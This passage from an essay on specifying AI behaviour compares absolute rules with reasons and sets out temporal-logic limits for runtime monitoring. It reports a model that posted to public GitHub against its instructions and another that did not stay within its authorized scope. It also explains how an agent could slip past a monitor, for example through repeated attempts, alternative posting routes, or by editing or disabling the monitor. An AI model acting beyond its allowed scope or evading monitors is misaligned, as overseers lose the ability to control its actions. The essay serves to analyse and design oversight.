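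For a weapon that could kill millions, the right-hand side is enormous even if b is small, and good reasons to help build one are hard to imagine. For most everyday requests, unusual circumstances are common and mistakes are mild, so judgment works better. This is a reason to combine the two forms, for example in a document with a few absolute rules and many reasons. However, writing "never" in such a document doesn't guarantee that the model will follow the rule, because it still has to recognize when the rule applies and comply.

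The results on multiple instructions raise another problem for prose. If models fail to combine a handful of formatting rules, it is reasonable to doubt that they follow thousands of words about character and judgment. Defenders of prose can answer that a few reasons may replace a long list of rules, and that a developer can train a model on such a document so its behaviour doesn't depend on a prompt. The experiments on instruction load don't support either answer, because they tested rules in prompts and did not compare them with reasons. Critics of formal specifications also face a problem, because a harm that is too vague to write as a formula is often too vague to test for reliably in a model trained on prose.

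### Stating a limit and obeying it

These positions all concern how to describe what a system should do, but a system can fail even when the description is clear. In July 2026, OpenAI described a model that had posted to public GitHub, a code-sharing site, against its instructions. In September 2026, Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests.

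For the GitHub case, a developer could have written the limit as

G(public_post → approved),

which means that whenever the model posts something publicly, it must have approval. If the developer had simply put this formula in the model's prompt, it would have been one more instruction for the same network to process. Nothing in the notation would have made the model comply. Even the agent that Guo and colleagues trained to treat "avoid" as a hard constraint sometimes entered forbidden zones.

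The formula would have helped with detection. Suppose software examines everything the model sends out and sets *public_post* and *approved* at each step. Progression then turns the formula false at the first unapproved post, so an engineer can see when the breach happened. Limits suit this kind of monitoring because a single step can prove that an agent has broken an "always". No finite record can prove that an agent has broken an "eventually" that has no deadline, since the agent might still act later.

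Detecting a breach afterward may be too late, because other people can copy a public post within seconds. To prevent the breach, the monitor has to examine each action before it takes effect, as in the simulated home. It also has to recognize every way of posting. A detector that looks for uploads to GitHub might miss a comment on someone else's project, or a program the model writes now that posts the material an hour later.

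Repeated attempts make these gaps more serious. The household monitor explained each violation so that the agent could find an acceptable plan, but the same explanation can help an agent that keeps trying to finish its task find a violation that the monitor doesn't recognize. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting past the monitor, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A system that stops after the first blocked attempt and alerts a person avoids most of this risk, but it also interrupts harmless work whenever the monitor blocks an action by mistake.

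"Authorized scope" is harder to put into a formula than a ban on public posts. An engineer can list the files, accounts and websites that an agent may use, which leaves no real doubt about them. But the list doesn't determine whether an agent that may edit a file should delete half of it. Someone who asks an agent to fix a bug usually hasn't considered every change that might count as part of the fix, so part of the scope is defined only by what that person would say if asked.

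Even when a limit can be stated exactly, enforcing it depends on what the agent can do. An agent without the password to a GitHub account can't post through it, whether its instructions are in logic, in prose or missing altogether. A monitor offers much less protection if the agent can edit the monitor's code, switch it off or find another connection to the internet.
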